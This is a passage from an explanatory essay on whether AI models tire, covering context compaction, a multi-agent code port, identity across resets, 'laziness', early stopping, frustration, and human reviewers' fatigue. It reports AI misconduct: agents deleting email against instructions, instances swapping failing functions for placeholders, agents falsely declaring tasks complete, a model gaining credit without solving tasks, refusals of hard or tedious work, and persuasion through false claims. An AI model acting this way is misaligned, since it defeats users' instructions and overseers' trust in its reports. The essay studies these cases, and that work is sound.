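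Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so forgetting the instruction was probably not the whole problem. In one session, the summary had also redescribed the job as deleting promotional email and spam, and an agent with that goal might delete email even after a reminder.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed instructions of this kind in long records of earlier conversations and agent work. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. Most of the summarising models were small, and many of the records were separate conversations joined together, so a good model might keep more in an ordinary session. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of users' requirements. The summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those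 about what to leave alone.

A fairly simple remedy for this problem is to have a separate program extract the user's standing instructions and add them to the compacted context. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the instructions this way. Keeping the original task prompt, as *RECAP* does, protects the rules in that prompt but not those a user adds later.

### Eleven days, 64 instances

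Some jobs are too big for any single context. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The models wrote 690 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 690 times.

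Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that give instances tasks and pass their results to other instances. Up to 64 instances worked at once.

| Stage | What the instances did | What they worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote a translation guide and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Three hours of conversation with Sumner, and the old code |
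| Trial | Translated three files | The old files and the written guides |
| Translation | Translated all 1,448 files | The old files and the written guides |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | Lists of errors from the compiler |
| Testing | Fixed failing tests | Saved error messages |

No instance had to remember the whole project, because each could find what it needed for its own task in files. According to a separate guide by Anthropic (2026), a script checked which translated files existed on disk to work out what remained, so the work could stop and resume at any point. If reviewers kept finding the same mistake, the fix was to add a rule to the guide that every later instance would read, and to redo the affected files.

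For each file, one instance wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate contexts because Sumner thinks authors, including Claude, are biased towards getting their own work accepted. The engineer who built Anthropic's harness similarly found that agents praised their own mediocre work and that a separate evaluator was easier to make strict. But early evaluators noticed real problems and approved the work anyway, so a fresh context removes the author's reasoning without removing a model's general tendency to be lenient.

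Dividing the work among instances also caused problems. Two minutes into the first full run, some instances interfered with each other's work by using commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Later, instances told to make the code compile replaced functions that had errors with placeholders. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and corrected such problems by changing the instructions.

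According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the files took about two days, so most of the remaining time went into making the result work. Bun's existing tests all passed before Sumner adopted the new version. Users later found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, which the team has fixed. At list prices the work cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, but he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody can check his estimate. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the shipped version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the new code is in wide use.

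### A reset compared with a night's sleep

Someone who stops in the middle of a job can sleep, come back rested the next morning and still know why they rejected a certain approach. Starting a fresh context improves a model's work by removing the record of the job, including the reasons for rejecting that approach.

Starting a fresh context removes harmful text but doesn't replenish anything, since deleting only that text would help just as much. It is more like a shift change in a hospital, where a new nurse with the same training has to learn about the patients from notes, so their care depends heavily on those notes.

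Suppose a job depends on 20 details, and each handoff preserves any one of them with a probability of 98%. If every new instance writes its handoff from the last one, the chance that all 20 survive is

0.98^(20 × number of handoffs)

If each handoff keeps 67% of the details, 30% remain after three handoffs and 2% after ten. These losses don't build up if the details are in a file that every instance reads in full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in the rest of the session. An agent can still recover it from a file, which is how the Bun port could use so many instances.

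Because of these losses, a fresh context isn't always better than a long one. A person who needs sleep will usually do better at any job after it, but a model halfway through a proof may do worse after a reset if the handoff leaves out a failed approach and the new instance tries it again. Reorganising notes between tasks is closer to what sleep does for memory, but a developer can use it without a reset, or reset without using it.

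### Workers copied after a good night's sleep

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson considers a future in which computers run emulations of particular human brains, or "ems". An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Hanson says most ems would be "spurs", which last a few hours before they end or retire. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimates that a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so an eight-hour shift would take about 29 seconds.

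Spurs would let an employer avoid fatigue even though ems still get tired. Suppose an em wakes after a good night's sleep, and the employer makes ten spurs, copies that each work for four hours and then end. The employer gets 40 hours of work, all from recently rested copies. The original em remembers none of this work, so the employer has to save any useful lessons elsewhere, just as a model's harness saves notes.

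Language models resemble spurs, the short-lived copies of emulated people (ems) in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in that each instance starts from the same state. But an employer has to copy an em while it is rested, whereas a model with fixed weights stays the same, so a new instance can be started at any time.

The economist Bryan Caplan criticises the book on the economics website Econlib (2016). He says Hanson often argues that ems will do what people typically do in a given situation because ems are copies of people. In another Econlib post, he adds that the whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me". Hanson replies there that he describes ems in ordinary language about people because anything else would be unreadable, and that he isn't making philosophical claims.

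The argument Caplan describes is reasonable for tiredness, since an accurate copy of a brain that tires should tire too. It is much weaker for willingness to work. People don't start a morning's work knowing they will cease to exist at lunchtime, so we can infer little from human behaviour about whether a spur would work calmly, object or refuse. The argument is weaker still for language models, because they aren't copies of anyone's brain.

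### Is the instance that resumes the one that stopped?

Harnesses give models conflicting accounts of who did the work before compaction. Anthropic's default compaction prompt tells the model that it wrote the transcript so far and that the summary will help it continue. After compaction, OpenAI's programming tool Codex tells the model that "another language model" started the problem, according to a prompt reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). In both cases, the same weights continue from a summary.

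If instances with the same weights are the same agent, the agent survives a reset, but all 64 instances that worked on Bun were then one agent, including those that reviewed the others' work. The philosopher David Chalmers instead identifies the thing a user talks to with a virtual instance, a single conversation that may move between servers. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), when a conversation moves, the new server processes the existing transcript with the same model and recreates nearly the same internal activity. Moving or pausing a conversation therefore preserves almost everything. After compaction, no server recreates the activity that went with the deleted text. On this view, compaction interrupts the conversation more than a week's pause does.

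*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) says that an agent before and after compaction comes across as two entities, one informed and the other naive. People also forget most of what happens to them without becoming someone else, but they differ from agents in how much they lose at once, and when. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces the problem to models keeping no internal state between calls. If so, the question of whether an agent is still the same entity arises at every call, and a reset only makes it easier to notice.

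*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) places an agent's identity in its lasting memory and code. On this account, an agent can survive a reset, or even a change of model, if its memory and unfinished work carry over. This fits how people use such agents, but a developer can give the same memory to two instances at once. The two are separate from then on, so they can't both be the original agent. Sleep doesn't raise this problem, because only one person wakes up. The paper treats part of the answer as a decision, and its rules cover who may authorise a successor.

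An agent's conversation history may not be enough to preserve its character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent whose harness kept the conversation but dropped its persona and standing instructions after the first turn. The agent then no longer behaved reliably as its assigned character.

For most users, the practical question is whether the instance that resumes will keep the agreements they made with the previous one. Someone who asked an agent not to delete any emails would hardly accept the excuse that a different agent deleted them. A developer who wants the agent to be the same in this sense has to carry its obligations across the reset as well as its progress.

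## Why do language models cut work short or say they are tired?

Users often call a model lazy or tired for three behaviours that can occur separately. It may do less than the user asked, for example by writing half a program and leaving a comment where the rest should go. It may abandon a task, either by giving up openly or by claiming success too early. It may also write that it is exhausted or hopeless, even while it carries on working.

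### The winter of 2023

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, had become lazy. They said it refused some requests and ignored others, according to *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024). The ChatGPT account on X acknowledged the complaints in December.

One guess was that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down for the winter holidays. A model can only get the month from text in its context, so an experimenter can test this by changing only the date there.

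Rob Lynch tested whether the date in GPT-4 Turbo's instructions affected the length of its answers (Willison, 2023). He sent the same programming request 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The average length was 4,298 for the May answers and 4,086 for the December answers, about 5% less. By a t-test, the usual way to compare two averages, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was less than one in four million.

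DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports an objection from Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard. The t-test assumes that answer lengths follow a bell curve, and they don't. Arawjo used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. A t-test is usually still reliable on skewed data when each group has nearly 500 answers, so his objection isn't decisive. But even if the difference is real, a 5% drop in length is too small to explain why a model would refuse to finish a program.

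Other people suspected that OpenAI was shortening answers to save money. Semafor cites an estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and its journalist Louise Matsakis pointed out that a lazier chatbot costs less. That gives OpenAI a motive, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did it on purpose.

OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced an updated GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January. CIO Dive quotes OpenAI as saying the update was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". OpenAI responded with a new model, so the cause was probably in the old one's training. But OpenAI didn't say what had gone wrong, and if the old model had been imitating a winter break, that would have ended by late January anyway.

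### When the settings are the cause

In a better-documented case, Claude Code users complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude's work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to its own software.

| Change | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
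| A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test of quality |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Developers who used the same models without this software saw no change, which rules out the weights as the cause.

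The bug in the second row made Claude work worse after an hour's pause, whereas rest usually helps people. This happened because the software kept discarding Claude's reasons for its earlier decisions after the pause.

This is Anthropic's own account, but the company reversed all three changes and admits that its internal tests didn't reproduce the problem at first. It also admits that it knew medium effort scored slightly lower, and accepted the loss because some users found the high setting too slow. Users were therefore right that something had got worse, but those who concluded that Claude had lost interest in their work were wrong about the cause.

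### Agents that stop too soon

Agents can stop on their own even with plenty of time and context left. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measured this by asking agents to write 104 whole software projects. It counted a run as an early stop if the agent declared the job finished in fewer than 100 turns.

| Model | Declared the job finished within 100 turns | Never declared it finished |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% |
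| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% |

The paper attributes the early stops to overconfidence. The cut-off is crude, because an agent that properly finished a small project in 80 turns would also count as stopping early. Still, models given the same jobs behaved very differently, so job length can't be the whole explanation.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 46 long tasks, and they failed more often by running out of time than by quitting. In 79% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. Early exits and software errors made up the other 21%.

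*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case. The model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project from beginning to end. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had a hypothesis but no experiment, yet it announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. In a conversation, handing back to the user after one stage is normal and often polite. The agent may have been following that habit though nobody was there to reply.

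*BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents acting on behalf of patients in simulated cases. They often stopped early and often reported a case as complete when it wasn't. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no work at all, so the agents usually started the job and left it incomplete.

The researchers then gave the agents a verified route through each case. The share of cases that met the strict standard rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Google's Gemini Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark. This suggests the agents could carry out the steps once they knew them, and had mostly stopped because they hadn't found the route. Removing friction from the cases didn't help, which counts against the idea that agents quit when a process becomes tiresome. But searching for a route is work too, so the experiment can't fully distinguish agents that can't search further from agents that tend not to.

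Lowering the amount of reasoning also reduced the strict pass rate, to 10.6% for Gemini Flash and 17.0% for Muse Spark. The rate at which Muse Spark completed the required outcome fell by only 8.5 percentage points. Most of the drop in its strict pass rate came from failing the other requirements, which is roughly what people mean by cutting corners.

*Back to Basics* (2026) shows that training can make an agent stop early. The researchers trained a web-browsing agent on short exercises that each used one or two basic skills. On the longer tasks in WebArena-Lite, the agent's typical run then shrank from 40 steps, the maximum allowed, to 8. When the researchers repeated the training without the last step of each exercise, in which the agent declares that it is done, the new agent used all 40 steps in 96% of runs.

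But its success rate was 22.5%, compared with 20.3% for the agent that stopped early, a difference well within chance. Another agent in the same paper reached 36.4%. The training had caused the early stopping, but the agent would have failed anyway because it couldn't combine the basic skills into a whole task.

Training can also make agents work for too long, because their persistence depends partly on the examples they learn from. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. Those trained on the shortest runs gave up too easily. Those trained on the longest were better at recovering from trouble, but on easy tasks they carried on after they had a working answer and sometimes broke it. On one such task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and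 the 16K agent in three of eight. Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but *Termination Lag* (2026) also concludes that programming agents often keep working long after they have solved a problem.

### "I am a disgrace"

In June 2025 a user of Google's Gemini shared a programming session in which the model wrote "I quit". Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix* (2025) reports that Gemini also called the code cursed and itself a fool. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that Gemini then deleted the files it had written. Another session that summer ended with Gemini calling itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible universes, then repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times, by PC Gamer's count (2025).

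Google's Logan Kilpatrick called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was not having that bad a day. According to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*, the company said the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that it had already released partial fixes. A loop explains the 86 repetitions, but not why the model repeated a self-critical phrase instead of, for example, a line of code.

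In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A separate model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each model.

After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, had reached strong emotion. Its average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini models also had raised ratings. Models from every other family, including Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen, reached strong emotion less than 1% of the time. The judge was a Claude model and could have favoured its own family, but when GPT-5-mini rated a sample of 260 replies, its ratings were within one point of the judge's on 78% of them.

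The rise over eight turns resembles a person's growing exasperation after repeated failures, but the models had failed only a handful of times and most stayed calm. So neither long work nor repeated failure is enough to produce the words.

To find out where the behaviour comes from, the researchers compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They had each version continue the beginning of a reply. The earlier versions behaved much alike, but the training reduced the frustration in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. When the opening was neutral, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations showed strong emotion, compared with 2% for its earlier version and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. Some of this language therefore seems to come from ordinary human writing, and the developer's training then strengthens or weakens it.

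Reassuring instructions roughly halved Gemma's average rating in short conversations, but 10.5% of replies still showed strong emotion. The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to the puzzles, teaching it to prefer the calm reply to the frustrated one. This cut the share of highly frustrated replies across all their tests from 35% to 0.3%, without lowering its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

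Such training might teach a model to hide its frustration without removing the cause. Soligo and colleagues found that changing only the later layers, which are closest to the output, didn't work well, whereas changing a few earlier layers did. Signs of emotion in the middle layers also fell, even while the model processed highly frustrated text. These results suggest the training altered more than the wording. But when the researchers gave the new model a reply that was already full of despair, 38% of its continuations stayed highly frustrated, so the training was less effective once a spiral had started.

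### Tedium in the system cards

Anthropic's report on the testing and risks of Claude Opus 4.6, the *System Card* (2026), includes a section on the model's possible welfare. Based on a review of the model's training, it reports an "aversion to tedium", meaning that Claude sometimes avoided tasks that required a lot of manual counting or similar repetitive effort. According to the card, this is unlikely to be a major welfare problem, but Anthropic will monitor whether Claude "experiences such tasks as intrinsically unrewarding" and hopes to reduce the aversion.

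The card gives no rate, no example and no account of what Claude did instead of counting. Avoiding the work could be sensible, since language models often miscount and a short program would do better. This avoidance is the closest thing to boredom in the card, but the evidence is weak.

The card says more about a behaviour it calls answer thrashing, which also appeared in training. In its example, Claude worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, wrote 48, corrected itself and wrote 48 again, with growing exasperation. At one point it suggested that a demon had possessed it. The correct answer was 24, but Anthropic's training data wrongly listed 48, so Claude had been rewarded for writing that. Researchers traced the "48" to a pattern inside the model that was already active while it read the question.

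Anthropic also looked for features, patterns of internal activity that researchers have linked to particular concepts. A feature for panic and anxiety and another for frustration were active during answer thrashing. The frustration feature was also active when Claude got stuck on a hard integral. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, including many long stretches of reasoning in which Claude expressed no distress. Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary trial use.

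Secondary accounts describe similar tests in the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The online summary *Task Preferences* says that Anthropic had the model choose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,600 invented tasks. Its choices favoured difficult tasks more strongly than those of any earlier model, which fits a dislike of tedious work. But Rathod (2026), a blogger, reports from the same card that the model refused tasks it found too difficult. Both findings can be true, since choosing a hard task from a list takes less work than doing it.

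*Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, by the software company Vellum, reports that Anthropic measured an internal signal associated with desperation. The signal climbed as the model kept failing at a task and dropped sharply when the model found a way to get credit without solving the problem. If the account is accurate, this is the closest parallel so far to a state that builds up during work and ends when the work does. But the signal rose with repeated failure rather than with time spent working, and its rise before the cheating doesn't prove that it caused the cheating.

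### Telling the explanations apart

These cases suggest five explanations. The model may imitate people who write about being tired, or who quit. Its training may have rewarded short answers or early endings. The product's settings may limit its effort. The model may be unable to do the task. Or some internal state, felt or not, may steer it towards stopping. The table gives a test to distinguish each pair of explanations.

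| Explanations | Test | Sign of the first | Sign of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation or training | Compare the model before and after assistant training | Both versions do it | Only the later version does it |
| Imitation or settings | Change a human cue, such as the date, and separately the effort setting | The cue matters | The setting matters |
| Imitation or inability | Remove examples of quitting from the context | The model finishes | It still fails |
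| Imitation or internal state | Weaken the internal signal without changing the text | It still quits | It quits less |
| Training or settings | Run the same weights at full effort without the product's instructions | Answers stay short | Answers reach full length |
| Training or inability | Retrain without the reward for stopping | Success rises | Runs get longer but still fail |
| Training or internal state | Ask for equally long answers on varied and repetitive material | Both come out short | Only the repetitive one does |
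| Settings or inability | Raise the effort and the time limit | The model finishes | It still fails |
| Settings or internal state | Keep the settings and vary the number of earlier failures | No change | More failures, more quitting |
| Inability or internal state | After repeated failure, give a new task the model usually completes | It completes the task | It gives up on that too |

The explanations can combine, so a test may show that both matter. Weakening the despair signal could reduce quitting even if the model is imitating a despairing writer, because the imitation may need some internal representation of despair. In the last test, the model could also copy the record of failures, so the experimenter should describe the failures in neutral language and compare the results with those from a context of equal length in which the earlier work succeeded.

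Settings clearly explain the Claude Code complaints. Agents seem to stop early mostly because of inability and habits from training. An internal state is a more plausible explanation for the frustrated language, because researchers have found signals that accompany it, and Soligo and colleagues reduced the signals and the language together. Context anxiety could come from training or from an internal state, and Anthropic doesn't distinguish between them in its account.

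### Can a model tell us?

The simplest test would be to ask the model whether it is tired. The usual objection is that the answer may show only what the training rewarded, since developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

Recent models also question their own reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic found this model called its reports unreliable in 97% of cases, because it couldn't observe its own workings. In 74%, it said it might be answering positively only because of its training. Mowshowitz thinks the model's good results on welfare tests may mainly show that it is good at taking tests. Training may also have produced the model's disclaimers.

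A model's answer about whether it is tired can still be evidence after training if the answer varies with the model's state. Suppose an experimenter thinks a model is equally likely to be in a state like tiredness or not. If training makes it deny being tired 95% of the time in either case, the experimenter learns nothing from its answer. If it instead says it is tired 20% of the time when the state is present and 5% of the time when it is absent, that answer raises the probability of the state to 80%, while a denial lowers it only to 46%. Training a model to deny tiredness therefore makes its denials weak evidence, but a rare admission could still be informative.

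Nobody knows those percentages, because nobody has an independent way to tell when the state is present. Researchers can check whether reports agree with other measurements. For Mythos Preview, the summary *Model Welfare* lists three things that gave Anthropic slightly more confidence: the model's answers were less formulaic, leading questions swayed it less, and the tasks it said it preferred tended to match readings from its internal emotion signals. People's reports need the same check, since the volunteers on six-hour nights rated themselves only slightly sleepy while their lapses kept rising.

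A researcher could test a model's statements about tiredness by asking it, before each of several hundred tasks, how likely it is to stop early, then counting how often it does. If its forecasts were more accurate than those of a second model that had read the same context, the first model would have some access to its own condition. Otherwise, its statements about tiredness would add nothing to what anyone could work out from that context.

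When a model's reports agree with its internal signals, the agreement is weaker evidence if a developer has trained on either one. Opus 5 told Anthropic's interviewers that training it to express less distress might leave the underlying states unchanged. Soligo and colleagues have the same worry about more capable models, even though the internal signs of distress fell in Gemma. Training a model not to complain may remove whatever caused the complaints, but the developer can then no longer use complaints to check whether it did.

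## What happens when tireless systems work with or against people who tire?

The people who work with a language model can get tired, whether or not the model can. A model can produce text all night, but somebody usually has to check, correct or reply to that text.

### Checking work that is nearly always right

Checking a reliable system is much like the job of Mackworth's radar watchers, because people have to notice a rare problem when most of what they see is fine. Watching for a long time makes people worse at this, but even rested people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when no more than one image in ten contains one. The paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for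 baggage screeners. This happens partly because people become more reluctant to report a target, as they do on a radar watch. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 changes to a program each week, spending five minutes on each. If the system writing the changes gets 50 wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, the reviewer catches 40 and 10 get through. If a better system gets only 5 wrong, the reviewer might miss 40% of them, catching 3 and letting 2 through. Fewer errors get through with the better system, but the reviewer finds one about every 28 hours of reading instead of about every two. According to the theory of rational inattention, a sensible reviewer would then start to skim.

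A baggage screener knows what a knife looks like, but a false sentence in a model's report can be as well written as the true ones around it. To find it, the reader has to look up the facts or work out the answer, which can mean redoing much of the job. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased programmers' workload, whatever their experience. Its explanation is that programmers still had to understand the code and also had to compare it with the AI's account. The increase was about as large for short pieces of code as for long ones.

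People also trust systems that are usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency in medicine, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are multitasking at the end of a shift.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how tireless systems affect a workplace comes from software. Programmers propose changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

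The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI use was associated with about 1.5 times as many. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

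Automated reviewers took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies the human shares to the growth in volume, so its numbers are approximate.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
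| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review at all | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This looks like a fixed supply of careful reading spread over much more code, though the study didn't measure whether anyone was tired.

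The company's usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of unmerged work rose from 9% to 15%. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But people have to notice a fault before they can undo it, so these measures become less sensitive as people read less of the code. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may not see the same gains.

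*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Their AI-written pull requests were less likely to get a formal review from a second person, typically by about 8 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request. The drop could mean reviewers pay less attention, but it would also happen if AI writes more lines to do the same job.

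### Busier and more tired

Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business spent eight months observing a technology company of about 200 people. She and Aruna Ranganathan, also at Haas, conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview that AI tools intensified the work in three ways.

People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what had been breaks. They also worked on several jobs at once, sometimes running several agents during a meeting. Nobody had asked most of them to do this, and many enjoyed it at the time. Some described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off, but only when they looked back.

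The opportunity-cost theory of effort may explain the lost breaks. People gain little by staying to wait for a colleague who has gone home, but when an agent could be working, every pause seems like a waste. The study can't show how much more people worked, or how common this is elsewhere, because it followed one company and had no comparison group.

The term "AI brain fry" comes from a *Harvard Business Review* article by researchers from Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. They surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates of AI Brain Fry, Report Finds*. They asked whether respondents had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research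 finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates from about 9% among managers to 26% in marketing.

Overseeing AI was the most tiring way to use it. Workers whose jobs involved a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with little. Using AI for routine tasks was associated with less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue. The journalist Sasha Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that people reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

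All of this is self-reported, and the survey asked people only once. Someone with too much work may use more AI tools because of it, and would be tired and ready to leave even without AI. The question also asks people to attribute their fatigue to AI, and "ever" could mean a single bad afternoon. Still, the descriptions fit ordinary fatigue. One finance director couldn't tell whether the work still made sense and had to come back to it the next day.

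### When the side that can go on longer wins

When the two sides compete, endurance is sometimes an advantage in itself. It helps when every message from one side needs a reply, the number of messages is unlimited, and whoever stops replying loses, but not in a sealed-bid auction, where each bidder makes one offer.

Suppose a customer disputes a £60 charge with a company that uses a model to answer complaints. Each of the model's replies may cost the company only pennies. Each exchange takes the customer 15 minutes, which they value at £5, and has a 10% chance of getting the money back. An exchange is therefore worth £6 on average, so the customer should continue. If the model keeps asking for more documents and the chance falls to 5%, an exchange is worth only £3, and the customer should give up, even if they are in the right and not tired.

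In this example the customer loses because their time has other uses, and fatigue would make them give up sooner. In the six-hour experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, people who had done hard tasks all day accepted less money to avoid waiting or further effort. A company might therefore be able to offer smaller settlements at the end of the working day. This is a guess based on a laboratory task, and real negotiators have more at stake than €50.

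A customer can use a model too, and then neither side gets tired of writing. Rules can also remove the advantage of not getting tired, for example by sending a complaint to an independent adjudicator after two exchanges.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released in June 2026 and that has since been revised. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

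| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The volume of the AI's writing explains its lead over the coached debaters much better than its persistence does. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead vanished (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the fast one, so longer conversations weren't the reason for the lead. But it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead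 of 37, and across the groups the number of claims was closely correlated with the change in opinion. Whether the claims were true mattered less, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

The experiments could hardly have shown an effect of stamina, because conversations lasted ten turns at most and typically took 14 minutes. The human persuaders showed no sign of fatigue over a series of conversations. They were limited by how fast they could think and type, and rest would not have made them faster. The design also made them somewhat slower than in real life, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply.

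When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A persuader who returned every week might maintain the effect, and a model could do this for millions of people at once. The researchers leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. They also point out that people have to be willing to talk, and their participants were paid to.

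In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a fundraising firm. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

### Open-source maintainers

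Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, and the maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. An agent can write a pull request in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it. If a project gets 20 a day and each takes 15 minutes to judge, the maintainer spends five hours a day reviewing them. If one in ten is worth merging, each useful change takes two and a half hours of review.

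Studies of real projects count reviews and comments rather than maintainers' hours, so they measure the load only indirectly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds inside their company, perhaps because reviewers there were dealing with colleagues whose work they knew rather than strangers.

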